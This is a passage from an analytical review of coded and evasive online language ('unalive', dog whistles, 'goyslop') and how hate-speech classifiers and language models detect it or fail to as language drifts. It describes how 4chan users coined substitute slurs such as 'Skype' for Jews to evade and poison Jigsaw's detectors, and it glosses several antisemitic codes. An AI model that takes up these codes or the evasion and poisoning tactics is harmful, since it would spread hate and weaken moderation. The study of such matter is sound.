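The readers in this experiment were also language models, and they saw the code words without a community's shared background. The formula allows for this, because β is larger when readers share more background. TikTok users who have seen "unalive" hundreds of times understand it at once. But a word familiar to millions of people is likely to be familiar to a language model too, so in the long run a popular code word becomes much less effective at hiding its meaning.

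A more important limit for mourners and newsrooms is that every original statement was false, so Fillies and colleagues could not measure how often the models flag a harmless disguised message. They suggest that models can sometimes flag text because it looks odd rather than because of what it means. A model that did this would score well on their detection test but would also flag a mourner for writing "unalive".

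The trade-off varies with the kind of disguise. GPT-4o-mini still flagged more than 80% of the statements in which spelling changes had turned five words into unfamiliar strings, and it restored most of the words. Deutsche Welle also alters spellings, using symbols and asterisks instead of euphemisms because euphemisms are often specific to one language or group. Its audience can read the altered words easily, but so can a recent language model, so they may get past only a simple list of words. Zhao's film narrators avoid the trade-off almost entirely, because their viewers can hear the word that the caption disguises. A platform could detect these alterations by comparing the caption with a transcript of the audio.

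### Listing new words or reading them as plain ones

A company that notices "unalive" in its traffic can set its filter to flag any message containing the word. This is quick and catches every harmful message that uses the word, but it also flags every harmless one. If 10,000 posts contain "unalive" and 100 of them encourage self-harm, 99% of the flags would be wrong. Some users would then move to a new spelling, as they did on Instagram, and the company would have to update the filter again.

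Alternatively, the company can judge each message as if its author had used the plain word. The system treats "my brother unalived himself last year" as a statement about a suicide and leaves it up, but treats a message telling a stranger to "unalive yourself" as encouragement of self-harm. If the classifier missed 10% of the harmful posts and wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless ones, it would flag 90 harmful posts and 495 harmless ones. Most flags would still be wrong, but 9,405 fewer harmless posts would be affected, and 10 harmful ones would be missed.

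Language models have been able to decode much of this vocabulary for some time. In *Simple LLM based Approach to Counter Algospeak*, Fillies and Paschke (2024) asked GPT-4 for the meaning of terms collected for the interviews with TikTok creators. It got 79.4% right from the term alone, including "unalive". When given an example sentence for each of the 14 terms it had missed, it got 13 of them right, bringing the total to 98.5%. The test was easy because the prompts described the kind of disguise to expect, Fillies and Paschke had refined the prompts on the same terms, and newspapers had already explained many of the terms in 2022. But the improvement from a single sentence suggests that a filter should interpret a disguised word in context rather than look it up in a fixed table.

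A fixed table of substitutions would do the most damage with ordinary words that have gained a second meaning. Grierson reports that the actress Julia Fox left a flippant comment on a TikTok video about "mascara", not knowing that its creator was using the word to mean sexual assault. Software that always decoded "mascara" this way would make the opposite mistake and treat make-up tutorials as videos about assault.

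Judging messages as if they were plainly worded also repeats any mistakes the filter makes on plain wording, and better decoding cannot fix this. If the filter wrongly flags "my brother died by suicide", then correctly decoding "unalive" would cause it to flag a mourner who had used that word to avoid the filter, leaving her no way to say what she means. The company should therefore measure and reduce false positives on plainly worded posts about suicide before it starts decoding disguised ones.

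Publishing those figures might also persuade some people to go back to plain words. Assurances alone have not worked on Douyin, where creators kept altering words after the company said they did not need to. A published false positive rate would at least let them check their beliefs, though many would probably want to see their own plainly worded posts stay up before changing their habits.

For people seeking help, the response to a flagged post matters as much as the flag. If a filter does not recognise "I want to unalive myself", the writer may get no offer of support. If the company removes every post that contains the word, the writer loses both the post and any replies from people who might have helped. If the filter classifies the message as a plain statement of suicidal intent, the company can show the writer a crisis line and leave the post up.

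A list can also be useful for offering help instead of removing posts. By June 2022, TikTok was showing a helpline number in response to searches for at least one disguised phrase for suicide. Showing that number to someone who doesn't need it, such as a film narrator checking a caption, does almost no harm, so the company can tolerate far more false positives than it could when removing posts. But TikTok showed the helpline in place of any videos, so people searching for others who had been through the same thing could not find them that way.

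## Antisemitic code words that spread into general use

"Unalive" began as a joke, and many people who say it now have never thought about filters. Some antisemitic vocabulary has spread in a similar way, but the people who coined it meant it to be hostile. By the time such a word reaches videos about healthy eating, some people repeating it know its history and others don't, but a filter receives the same word from both groups.

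Political code words are usually called dog whistles. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023) lists 340 in English, most of them American. One is "cosmopolitan", which most people take to mean worldly but some antisemites use to mean Jewish. If challenged, a speaker can claim to have meant only the innocent sense.

Mendelsohn and colleagues also tested how dog whistles affect a classifier. They filled 237 hateful sentence templates with a group's ordinary name, a slur or a dog whistle, and scored the results with Perspective. On average, the sentences with dog whistles got the lowest toxicity and identity-attack scores. Some of the low identity-attack scores are defensible. "Bankers" is on the list of dog whistles, but a sentence expressing hatred of bankers attacks an ethnic group only if the writer means Jews, and the templates don't show whether the writer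 does.

### The 2016 campaign on 4chan

/pol/, the "politically incorrect" board on the anonymous discussion site 4chan, is known for extreme content. *Kek, Cucks, and God Emperor Trump* (Hine, Onaolapo and colleagues, 2016) reports that 12% of /pol/ posts contained a term from the Hatebase list, compared with 2.2% of tweets.

On 19 September 2016, *Google Is Fighting Internet Trolls With AI* (Rowe, 2016) reported that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw was developing a program to identify online harassment. Three days later, a thread on /pol/ proposed "Operation Google" in response. Users would replace slurs with the names of technology companies, writing "Google" for Black people and "Skype" for Jews.

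The evidence of evasion is unusually strong here because the new usage appeared within days of news about the filter, and the people who proposed it explained why. They also wanted to "poison" the detectors. A classifier retrained on abusive posts full of company names might start to flag harmless mentions of those companies.

On the day of the thread, "Google" appeared on /pol/ at more than five times its normal rate and "Skype" at almost double. The burst had ended by 26 September, though both words stayed somewhat above their old levels. Use of the slurs did not noticeably fall, which makes sense because posters on /pol/ could still write them.

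The effect on Twitter is less clear. Hine and colleagues searched for five of the campaign's hashtags in a sample of 60 million tweets. On the busiest day, the most popular one appeared in only 5 of 3 million tweets. But people could use the code words without the hashtags. *Detecting the Hate Code on Social Media* (Magu, Joshi and Luo, 2017) searched for the words themselves and found a sharp rise in their use in the first week of October.

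The campaign counts as adversarial drift in the grid because a filter prompted it and its purpose was harmful. It does not quite fit Sethi and Kantardzic's stricter definition, because the users were reacting to news of a classifier still in development. Hine and colleagues also thought that the substitutes had become part of /pol/'s normal vocabulary. Later users may have been copying other posters without thinking of a filter, so the timing is strong evidence of evasion in the first wave of posts but weak evidence of it in later ones.

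### From 4chan to wellness videos

The vocabulary studied in *Lexical laundering* (Benzoni, 2026) has no such link to a filter. The study comes from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism. Benzoni uses "lexical laundering" for the process in which fringe vocabulary enters mainstream speech while an in-group keeps using it in its original sense. As more outsiders use a word innocently, members of the in-group can more easily deny that they mean anything else.

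ISD searched more than 15 platforms and forums for about 1,000 keywords, covering September 2025 to March 2026. Only 30% to 50% of the matches were relevant, so a language model classified every post using the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance's working definition of antisemitism. The model scored an F1 of 0.87 against hand-labelled samples. It classified about 305,000 posts as antisemitic.

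About a quarter of those posts came from 4chan. ISD kept only 20% of the material it collected there, and Benzoni estimates the site's true share at about 60%. Of 47,119 posts in which users abused each other in antisemitic terms, 51% came from 4chan, or 84% after a correction. Multiplying the 4chan posts by five and leaving the other sources unchanged gives the same 84%. But ISD had also cut several other large sources to 20%, so the corrected share is probably too high.

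Benzoni describes four cases, arranged by how far each had spread.

| Vocabulary | Spread |
|---|---|
| Antisemitic slurs with an openly homophobic suffix | Nearly three-quarters of uses were on 4chan |
| An invented number that mocks the Holocaust's death toll | Steady on forums for years, then a sharp rise on X from October 2023 |
| "Goyslop", a word for processed food | Almost entirely on forums through 2023, then a surge on X and other platforms from late 2025 |
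| "-maxxing", a suffix from misogynist forums, now used for improving almost anything | Mainstream, with Google searches peaking in early 2026; extremists now attach it to antisemitic terms |

The slurs probably stayed on 4chan because nobody could pass them off as harmless. "Goyslop" is easier to pass off because it can sound like ordinary slang for junk food to someone who doesn't know that "goy" is the Hebrew and Yiddish word for a non-Jew. The term came from a conspiracy theory on 4chan that Jewish elites spread unhealthy food to weaken everyone else.

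Health and wellness creators adopted the word, and it became popular in the Make America Healthy Again movement, which also portrays processed food as something elites use to harm the public. One creator used it in 37 videos in six months, and one of that creator's posts drew 205,000 engagements. A candidate for governor of Florida used the word for school cafeteria food at a campaign event. When questioned, he claimed ignorance, then said he had used it because it was funny. He has denied being antisemitic.

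### How much of the hostile meaning survived

To show that the word's original meaning survived, Benzoni quotes users who still spell it out, including one who claims that Jews supply the food to keep others unhealthy. These posts show that some people still use the word in the hostile sense, but not how common that is. Benzoni also describes mainstream users who mean only bad food and know little of the word's history.

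Hostile and non-hostile uses of a word can grow at the same time. Suppose a word appears 1,000 times a month on forums, and 900 of those uses are hostile. Two years later it appears 100,000 times a month, and 5,000 uses are hostile. Hostile uses have risen more than fivefold, while their share has fallen from 90% to 5%. Benzoni gives no such breakdown for "goyslop". The charts show mentions of the word in any sense, and they start years before the period in which ISD collected the classified posts. They are good evidence that the word spread, but not that its hostile meaning did.

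People on X now apply the word to television, streaming and gambling apps as well as food. Benzoni interprets this as an extension of the conspiracy theory, since antisemites have long claimed that Jews control the media. It could equally be the ordinary widening of a slang term, from junk food to junk of any kind. A user Benzoni cites complained that the word had become so popular it had lost its original meaning, which fits the second explanation better.

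### Evidence from timing

If people used a word in its hostile sense before a filter existed, they did not coin it to get past that filter. A word that appears just after a filter is harder to interpret without a thread like the one on /pol/, because other events in the same week could have prompted it.

Surges are especially easy to misread. The rise of the invented death toll on X coincided with the start of the war in Gaza. *A Group-Specific Approach to NLP for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) cites research finding that antisemitic rhetoric rose sevenfold on French social media channels and thirteenfold on German ones between early 2020 and 2021, largely because people blamed Jews for Covid-19. Both rises can be explained without assuming that users were evading a filter. Magu and colleagues linked a peak in code words around 4 October 2016 to the second presidential debate, but that debate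 took place on 9 October.

The date of first use can also be wrong. 4chan deletes old threads, and in 2016 it archived them for only about seven days, so the earliest surviving example of a word may be copied from an earlier post that nobody saved.

### Evidence from the communities a word passes through

People seem to carry vocabulary from one community to another. Schmitz (2022), in *Quantifying How Hateful Communities Radicalize Online Users*, studied Reddit users who became active in four communities devoted to racism, misogyny or fat-shaming. Their use of hate words elsewhere on Reddit rose after they joined. Some may have joined because their views were already changing, so part of the rise might have happened anyway.

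Benzoni thinks people who are active on both 4chan's /pol/ board and X carry words from one to the other. This is plausible but hard to verify, because 4chan users need no account and rarely use a lasting name that researchers could match to an X account.

A word's hostile origin is also weak evidence of what it means now. In an interview with Scientific American, a writer on etymology recalls "pilled" and "maxxing" passing from 4chan to Reddit and then into the mainstream. Millions of people now use slang of this kind to talk about sleep or exercise. *Evolving linguistic divergence on polarizing social media* (2023) points out that political groups' vocabularies can also grow apart through natural drift and differences in topic. A word that one side uses more often therefore isn't necessarily a code.

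Even within an extremist community, many uses of code words are harmless. For *IYKYK*, de Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025) collected 19.4 million posts from the white supremacist forum Stormfront and from Incels, a forum for men who blame women for their lack of relationships. Experts judged 3,050 candidate words from each forum, mainly by asking whether seeing a word in a neutral setting would make them more likely to think its user belonged to the community. They accepted 1,401 words from Incels and 399 from Stormfront.

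A filter that flagged all of these words would detect group membership rather than harm. One post in the collection, for example, uses three in-group words to recommend exercise and looking after one's health. The words can also become less reliable signs of membership over time. Words containing "maxx" were among the common types on the Incels list, which used posts up to November 2024, but the suffix has since become so popular that it is much weaker evidence of belonging to the forum.

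### Evidence from surrounding words and targets

Magu and colleagues used the rest of the tweet to tell apart the two senses of the 2016 code words. They labelled 1,999 tweets and trained a classifier on which words each contained. It caught 83% of the hateful tweets but also flagged 25% of the harmless ones.

About half of the labelled tweets were hateful, which makes the classifier look more useful than it would be in practice. Most people who write "Skype" or "Google" mean the companies. If 1% of the tweets containing these words were hateful, only about 3% of the flags would be right. More context and a newer model should do better, but some of the terms associated with hateful tweets were unfair clues as well as weak ones. The strongest association was with #MAGA, a slogan of Donald Trump's presidential campaign, and its correlation was only 0.149. A classifier that relied on it would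 be more likely to flag his supporters wrongly.

Nearby words can also be misleading when someone objects to the code. One tweet in the collection listed several code words to warn a racist user that other people understood them. Magu and colleagues labelled it harmless because it defended the targeted communities, although it used much the same words as an attack.

That decision depended on whom the tweet attacked, which is often a better clue than vocabulary. A moderator can replace the suspected code word with the name of the group it may stand for. If a sentence about "Skypes" makes sense only when the word refers to people, the writer is almost certainly using the code. The test fails with "goyslop", because the sentence is about food whether or not the writer intends the antisemitic meaning, and it may not mention the people the conspiracy theory blames.

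### An account's other posts

When a post is ambiguous, other posts by the same person may clarify its meaning. Someone who calls a snack "goyslop" and regularly writes about a Jewish plot probably means the word in its original sense. The innocent reading is more likely if the person's other posts are all recipes.

*Modeling Users and Online Communities for Abuse Detection* (Mishra, Yannakoudakis and Shutova, 2021) reviews attempts to use this information. In one study, adding users' recent tweets and similar tweets by other people raised a classifier's F1 from 70.3% to 77.4%. In another, adding information on who followed whom raised F1 from 72.3% to 75.1% for racism and from 72.1% to 82.8% for sexism. Adding only the author's gender barely helped, raising F1 from 73.89% to 73.93%.

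Some of these gains may not carry over to other users. Mishra and colleagues warn that if a few people write most of the comments in a dataset, a classifier can learn to recognise those people. If the dataset includes only a person's abusive comments, the classifier can learn to treat everything that person writes as abuse.

An account's connections are riskier evidence than what its owner has written. In the earlier example, 5,000 of the 100,000 uses were hostile. Suppose that half of the hostile posts and 5% of the others come from accounts that follow a well-known extremist. Flagging posts from those accounts would catch 2,500 hostile posts and 4,750 others. About two-thirds of the flags would be wrong, even though the connection is ten times as common among hostile posts. The people wrongly flagged might be journalists, researchers or curious readers.

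Magu and colleagues also listed potential "aggressors", accounts with at least four flagged tweets, which they judged the best cut-off for their sample. With a 25% false positive rate, someone who wrote ten harmless tweets containing the code words would have about a 22% chance of at least four flags, if the errors were independent. But a person who often writes about the same subject in the same way may trigger the same error repeatedly.

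A profile built for this purpose can also reveal a user's politics, religion or friendships, even if the user has written nothing harmful. If people work out that the system is stricter with a particular community, they can report that community's harmless posts and expect some reports to succeed. For these reasons, Mishra and colleagues prefer systems that use an author's history to interpret a comment over systems that classify the author as abusive. A label on the author can outlast the behaviour that led to it, and could keep someone out of even a conversation meant to repair the harm.

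Software that uncovers neo-Nazis' coded language could also be used to harm people who rely on such language for protection. Mendelsohn and colleagues note that people under authoritarian governments use coded language to avoid censorship, and that marginalised groups use it for safety.

### What knowledge of the community adds

Human readers differ in which codes they can recognise. Agarwal and Falade (2026) studied this in *Beyond Algorithmic Detection*, using posts from Reddit discussions about climate change. From 721,236 posts, they selected the 13,780 that scored highest on a measure of coded, evasive wording. They then distinguished two kinds of knowledge that help readers recognise such wording.

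Readers in general could tell when a label was a euphemism, but recognising it did not lower the harm attributed to the posts. Only experts could tell when a writer was misusing scientific jargon, and the assessed harm was 16.5% lower for them. Agarwal and Falade therefore recommend teaching users to recognise euphemisms but having experts review misused jargon. The lower figure does not justify leaving the jargon up, because most readers lack the knowledge that protects experts.

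A language model also assessed harm. Its ratings agreed substantially with the experts' consensus (κ = 0.73), but the correlation was 0.66, so the two sets of ratings shared less than half of their variation. A high score for evasive wording does not show that the writer was trying to evade anything, because people pick up euphemisms and jargon from each other, just as they pick up "goyslop".

Interpreting antisemitic code words requires knowledge of both Jewish life and the forums. Many Jewish readers will recognise "goy" at once, and a researcher who follows /pol/ will know the conspiracy theory. But some words on the lists come from the communities they now target. Jews used "goy" as an ordinary word long before antisemites adopted it, so a filter that treated it as a sign of antisemitism would flag Jewish users for their own vocabulary. An expert can prevent that mistake, but still may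 not be able to tell whether a wellness creator who uses the compound knows what it means.

### Finding and decoding new code words

Benzoni argues that lists of banned words can't keep up, and that filters that judge meaning will also fail because a laundered word appears in the same contexts as ordinary talk about food. ISD did not test such filters for this study. De Kock and colleagues' results are more encouraging, at least for decoding. When they asked the language model Llama 3.3 to define in-group words from Incels, 44.7% of its definitions were correct without example posts and 90.3% with ten.

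Prompts can also encourage a model to find hidden meanings. Mendelsohn and colleagues found that GPT-3 gave a dog whistle's covert meaning in 8.5% of answers to a plain question, but in 54.3% when the prompt defined dog whistles and hinted at a secret meaning. They tested only real dog whistles. A model prompted this way might also invent secret meanings for innocent words, and a platform would need to know how often this happens before relying on the model's answers.

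Finding code words that nobody has listed is much harder. Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues (2024), in *Making FETCH! Happen*, gave several systems a fifth of the known dog whistles in a collection of posts and asked them to find the rest. The score gives more weight to precision (P), the share of suggestions that are right, than to recall (R), the share of dog whistles found:

F0.5 = 1.25PR / (0.25P + R)

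Existing methods mostly scored below 5%. On Twitter, the best version of a method that looks for words used in similar ways had a precision of about 3%, so a reviewer would reject about 97 of every 100 suggestions. Sasse and colleagues' own system first finds posts that resemble those with known dog whistles, then uses a language model or other software to pick out suspicious terms. It improved scores by 2 to 20 points.

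The Twitter test was easier than real conditions in one way, because about one in seven of its tweets contained a known dog whistle, a higher share than in ordinary use. It may be too harsh in another way. A suggestion counts as correct only if the term is already in the reference list, so a system that found a new code word would lose points for it.

Benzoni suggests watching for old forum vocabulary that suddenly becomes popular on large platforms. This is more practical than searching for unknown words, since researchers can start with terms whose history they know. It would have flagged "goyslop" in late 2025, but also "-maxxing", which most people use harmlessly. A sudden rise is therefore a good reason to have someone read a sample of the posts, but not to have a filter remove them.

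### Responding to people who may not know

Removing every post that contains "goyslop" punishes people who only meant to criticise junk food, but ignoring the word means Jewish users keep encountering a conspiracy theory about themselves, whatever the writers intended. For ambiguous posts, a platform could instead show the writer a short note on the word's origin, which does little harm if the writer already knew it.

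There is some evidence that exposing a code can weaken it. An advertisement supporting George Bush's 1988 presidential campaign featured Willie Horton, a Black man convicted of murder and rape, and critics soon denounced it as racist. Mendelsohn and colleagues found that very conservative speakers in Congress used Horton's name in 1988, but more liberal speakers used it soon afterwards, presumably to criticise the advertisement. The name no longer worked as a dog whistle. "Goyslop" may last longer as a code, because people who learn its origin can still say they use it as a joke.

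A note would also help moderators interpret later posts. If a user stops using the word after reading the note, they probably had not known its antisemitic meaning. A user who continues can no longer claim not to know, but may believe that the word has lost that meaning, as it has for many of the people who use it.

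## Hate-speech classifiers tested on language from later years

In Britain, "gammon" is a kind of ham, but people also began to use it as an insult for red-faced men with right-wing views. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) uses the word to show how several changes can happen together. "Gammon" acquired a new sense (a person instead of a food), a new topic (politics instead of cooking) and a negative tone. People used the insult to mock their opponents and didn't need to evade a filter to do so, but a filter trained on older text might still have misclassified it as a reference to food.

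McGillivray, Alahapperuma and colleagues (2022) argue in *Leveraging time-dependent lexical features for offensive language detection* that a classifier can perform well even without the newest training data if it tracks changes in word meaning.

### Twenty models on posts from 2017 to 2022

Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested 20 models, none recent by 2026 standards. GPT-4o's training text ended in October 2023 and GPT-3.5 Turbo's in September 2021. The others were DeepSeek LLM 7B, Perspective, an earlier version of OpenAI's moderation filter, 11 open models from the FLAN-T5, FLAN-Alpaca and mT0 families, and four hate-speech classifiers based on RoBERTa, a small language model.

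The first experiment used 3,000 labelled English Reddit posts from Singapore, written between 2017 and 2022. For each year, the researchers calculated separate F1 scores for hateful and harmless posts, then averaged them to get macro F1, the measure also used in the competition on reclaimed slurs. A model can't get a high macro F1 by classifying only the more common kind of post well.

From 2017 to 2022, F1 on hateful posts fell for 15 of the 20 models, while F1 on harmless posts rose for 19. GPT-4o had the best average macro F1, at 0.71, but its score on hateful posts dropped every year. The table compares 2017 with 2022 for seven of the models. The last two columns are estimates based on the published scores.

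| Model | F1, hateful | F1, harmless | Hateful posts caught | Harmless posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.76 → 0.60 | 0.74 → 0.74 | 80% → 81% | 30% → 36% |
| FLAN-T5-xl | 0.75 → 0.56 | 0.76 → 0.76 | 73% → 66% | 22% → 30% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.68 → 0.53 | 0.46 → 0.49 | 86% → 93% | 66% → 67% |
| mT0-large | 0.50 → 0.38 | 0.55 → 0.63 | 48% → 49% | 43% → 44% |
| Perspective | 0.49 → 0.44 | 0.72 → 0.84 | 35% → 34% | 7% → 8% |
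| RoBERTa, round 1 | 0.42 → 0.33 | 0.73 → 0.83 | 27% → 23% | 0% → 7% |
| RoBERTa, round 4 | 0.51 → 0.37 | 0.72 → 0.80 | 37% → 30% | 8% → 14% |

Di Bonaventura and colleagues suggest that the models rely on older associations of words and miss newer ones. That may happen with words like "gammon", but much of the fall occurred because hateful posts made up a smaller share of the samples from later years.

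One model, FLAN-T5-small, never flagged a post as hateful in any year. If n is the harmless share of the posts, a model like that has a recall of 1 and a precision of n for harmless posts, so its F1 for them is

2n / (1 + n)

This score rose from 0.67 to 0.83, so the hateful share fell from about a half to 29%. When hateful posts are rarer, false alarms make up more of a model's flags, so its F1 for hateful posts falls even if it still flags the same share of hateful posts and the same share of other posts.

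The share of posts that are hateful and the two F1 scores are enough to estimate how many hateful posts a model caught. The paper cites mT0-large as an example of the decline, but it caught about half of the hateful posts in both years. GPT-4o caught about four-fifths in both. Even if GPT-4o's error rates had not changed, its F1 for hateful posts would have fallen from 0.76 to about 0.63.

A few models caught a smaller share of hateful posts in 2022. However, the 2017 scores are consistent with a sample of only about 120 posts, half of them hateful, so a seven-point difference could easily be chance. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that these models got worse at recognising hate as the language changed.

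### Other comparisons across time

Ali, Blackburn and Stringhini (2025) report a larger loss in *Evolving Hate Speech Online*. They tested models from Davidson and other researchers, who created a collection of about 25,000 labelled tweets, and found that accuracy fell from 90% to 76% on a newer set of posts. The difference in date may not explain the whole loss, because the two sets may also have differed in topic and in the share of hateful posts.

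Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) provide stronger evidence in *ParsHate*. They had three native speakers label 1,000 Persian tweets for each year from 2013 to 2022. One of the models they tested was a version of Llama 3 trained on tweets from 2020 to early 2023. Its recall, which doesn't depend on how common hateful tweets are, was 86% for tweets from 2022 but only 52% for those from 2013. GPT-5, which had no special training for the task, had a recall of 88% for 2022, 66% for 2013 and 50% for 2015.

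Llama 3 therefore performed much worse on tweets written several years away from its training data. However, its training data was newer than most of the test tweets, whereas a deployed filter's training data is usually older than the messages it receives. The early tweets may also be harder to classify. Bokaei and colleagues found that these tweets had a more varied vocabulary, partly because of the names in them. A model trained and tested only on tweets from 2013 had an F1 of 0.41, compared with 0.58 for the model trained on later tweets, but it had just 800 tweets to learn from. Training on all ten years raised the F1 for 2013 to 0.64 and slightly improved the F1 for 2022.

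In *Prompting Across Time*, Hoeken, Spliethoff and colleagues (2026) found that language models did better on insults in Early Modern English than on a modern hate-speech benchmark. They attribute this to the historical collection's labels, which separated offensive from inoffensive language more clearly.

### Swapping in new words

Comparisons between years mix changes in language with changes in topic and in who is posting. In their second experiment, Di Bonaventura and colleagues changed only the vocabulary, using 341 pairs of otherwise identical sentences in which one had a neologism (a recent word or sense) and the other had an older expression with the same meaning. The neologisms dated from 2020 to 2023. Some were new terms ("long covid"), some were built from existing words ("doomscrolling"), and others were existing words with new senses ("ice" for petrol and diesel vehicles).

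Since the two sentences mean the same, a classifier should give them the same label. If it labels one hateful and the other harmless, the label has flipped. For N pairs, with ŷ(s₁) and ŷ(s₂) as the labels a model gives to the two sentences of a pair, the flip rate is

(1/N) × Σ 1[ŷ(s₁) ≠ ŷ(s₂)]

where the bracketed term counts 1 for a flip and 0 otherwise.

| Model | Labels flipped | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
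| FLAN-T5-large | 16.0% | 0.47 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14.9% | 0.49 |
| FLAN-Alpaca-xl | 14.1% | 0.53 |
| mT0-large | 14.1% | 0.34 |
| FLAN-T5-xl | 14.0% | 0.60 |
| FLAN-T5-base | 11.2% | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o | 9.4% | 0.66 |
| Perspective | 2.9% | 0.71 |

The other 12 models flipped fewer than 10% of labels. Four of them, including OpenAI's filter, flipped none, but Di Bonaventura and colleagues discount these results because a model that gives every sentence the same label would also flip none. New words built from existing ones caused slightly more flips on average (6.5%) than new senses of old words (5.3%).

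These rates show that a harmless change of vocabulary can alter a classifier's decision. They provide much less evidence about missed hate, because only about 6% of the sentences were hateful, based on the scores of models that never flagged anything. Most flips must therefore have involved harmless sentences, and some flips corrected a mistake on the older wording. The experiment also did not test replacing the older expression with a familiar synonym. Any change of wording might cause some flips, so the share caused by the newness of the vocabulary is unknown.

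### Adversarial training and change over time

The four RoBERTa classifiers allow a more direct comparison of how well a model resists attack and how well it handles language change, because they differ in how many rounds of adversarial training they went through. In each round, people wrote posts meant to fool the current model, and the developers then trained the next version on them.

| Rounds | HateCheck, macro F1 | Posts from 2017 to 2022, macro F1 | Labels flipped by new words | Harmless posts flagged, 2017 → 2022 |
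|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 3.5% | 0% → 7% |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 5.9% | 12% → 20% |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 5.0% | 5% → 11% |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 6.5% | 8% → 14% |

More rounds greatly improved scores on HateCheck, the suite of short test cases that also showed Perspective's trouble with reclaimed slurs, but did not help with the Reddit posts. False positives rose by an estimated six to eight points in all four versions (last column). New words also caused more flips after the later rounds, though the first and fourth versions differed by only about ten sentence pairs.

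This makes sense because people who write training posts to fool a model target its current weaknesses, such as trouble with disguised insults or with sentences that negate an insult. They have no reason to use the slang of three years later, and could not know it. Di Bonaventura and colleagues also warn that posts written to deceive a model can give it an unrealistic picture of ordinary posts.

The result supports testing resistance to attack and resistance to drift separately. A filter that catches deliberately disguised hate speech may still fail on next year's slang. The evidence does not show that the two goals conflict. It comes from four versions of one small model, all of which had some adversarial training, and the fourth did about as well on the Reddit posts as the first. A company could combine adversarial examples with regular samples of recent posts, which this experiment did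 not try.

### Fixed benchmarks as a guide to later language

A benchmark such as HateCheck is fixed at publication, so it contains no later vocabulary. Di Bonaventura and colleagues ranked the 20 models on four fixed benchmarks and compared the rankings with the results of their two experiments. Seven of the eight correlations they report are negative, between −0.31 and −0.07, and the eighth is 0.19. All eight 90% confidence intervals include zero, so the results do not establish that models with better benchmark scores perform worse when language changes.

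The scores in the same paper suggest the opposite. Ranking the models by HateCheck score and by average macro F1 on the Reddit posts gives a correlation of about +0.70, and the other three benchmarks give correlations between +0.66 and +0.75. The reported correlations with the first experiment therefore seem to contain an error or to depend on a ranking that the paper does not explain.

In the published scores, models that do well on a fixed benchmark usually do well on the Reddit posts too. The clearest exceptions are the three RoBERTa versions with the most adversarial training, which rank first to third on HateCheck but ninth to eleventh on the Reddit posts. A benchmark is probably a poorer guide when developers have trained a model on examples much like those in the benchmark.

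### Newer models and new words

Newer models do much better on at least some new vocabulary. *New Terms, New Toxicity* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 490 harmful and 134 harmless sentences containing recent Chinese expressions or new senses of old ones. "Android", for example, can be an insult for someone supposedly poor or lacking taste. Perspective caught 5.9% of the harmful sentences, GPT-4o caught 55.8%, and Gemini 3 Flash caught 91.8%. None of the three flagged more than about 3% of the harmless ones.

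On general toxic and harmless text without new expressions, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash were about equally accurate, at 93.2% and 91.8%, so the newer model's advantage was specific to new vocabulary. Perspective's contrasting results on the two neologism tests may both arise because it mostly reacts to words that were in its training data. Such a classifier will give a steady label when the new word doesn't matter, as with "doomscrolling", but will miss an insult that depends entirely on the new word.

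Cui and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to search the web for expressions it might not understand. The share of harmful sentences it caught rose from 62.1% to 92.9%. Part of the gain may come from the training, which included other harmful expressions from the same list. The test also favoured searching, because the researchers generally accepted an expression as harmful only if the first page of Google results showed the harmful meaning. A filter that searches the web can handle new words without being retrained for each one, but only after someone has explained the word online.

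Carpenter, Samori and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media*, tested whether models could recognize tweets about opioids when the slang was unfamiliar. They took 80 tweets about opioids and 80 unrelated tweets with the same ambiguous slang, such as "smack", and replaced the slang with names of Pokémon characters. GPT-4, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then had to work out from the rest of each tweet whether it was about opioids. On average, 98% of the tweets they identified as being about opioids really were, but they missed 41% of the opioid tweets. The result may not carry over to hate speech, where the context can be harder to interpret.

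### Generation Alpha slang

Young people's slang changes quickly, and outsiders often misread it. In *Understanding Gen Alpha's Digital Language*, Mehta and Giunchiglia (2025) studied 100 expressions used by Generation Alpha, people born from 2010 onwards. They asked 18 parents, 12 professional moderators, 24 children aged 11 to 14 and four language models what each expression meant, how its meaning varied between platforms, and what harm it could do. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, sorted from highest to lowest score on possible harm.

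| Group or model | Meaning | Variation between platforms | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 11 to 14 | 98.0 | 96.0 | 92.0 |
| Claude | 68.1 | 56.2 | 42.3 |
| GPT-4 | 64.2 | 52.3 | 38.4 |
| Moderators | 72.0 | 45.0 | 38.0 |
| Gemini | 62.4 | 48.7 | 36.2 |
| Parents | 68.0 | 42.0 | 35.0 |
| Llama 3 | 58.3 | 42.1 | 32.5 |

The moderators recognised more of the basic meanings than the parents did, but barely more of the possible harms. The models did better with openly hostile expressions than with those whose harmful sense was recent. Claude, for example, recognised 75.8% of the direct risks and 41.5% of those that arose as an expression's meaning changed.

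The young people's near-perfect scores are partly circular, because answers were judged against interpretations that Generation Alpha had validated. The models also had to explain expressions rather than classify messages, and a model that knows an expression can be harmful may still misjudge a particular use of it. In one of the paper's gaming chats, "Let him cook" praises a skilled player, and in another it mocks an overconfident one. The study's main scores do not measure how often a model would mistake the praise for mockery.

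### Insults that kept their harmless senses

"Let him cook" has two uses at the same time, and some words keep two uses for decades. Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026), in *HALTT*, compiled a list of 19 English words that have both an insulting sense and a harmless one, including "snowflake", "ratchet", "curry" and "pansy". They began with more than 20,000 candidates from existing lists of abusive words and checked how often each appeared in American newspapers from 1770 to 1964 and in online posts from 2001 to 2024. They then used language models to judge which words had changed from neutral to offensive or the reverse, and reviewed the results by hand.

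Two runs of the same model had only about 20% of their selected words in common, so Franzese and colleagues ran each of two models ten times and kept the words that both models had selected at least once. The method still recovered all five words that the researchers had chosen in advance as a check.

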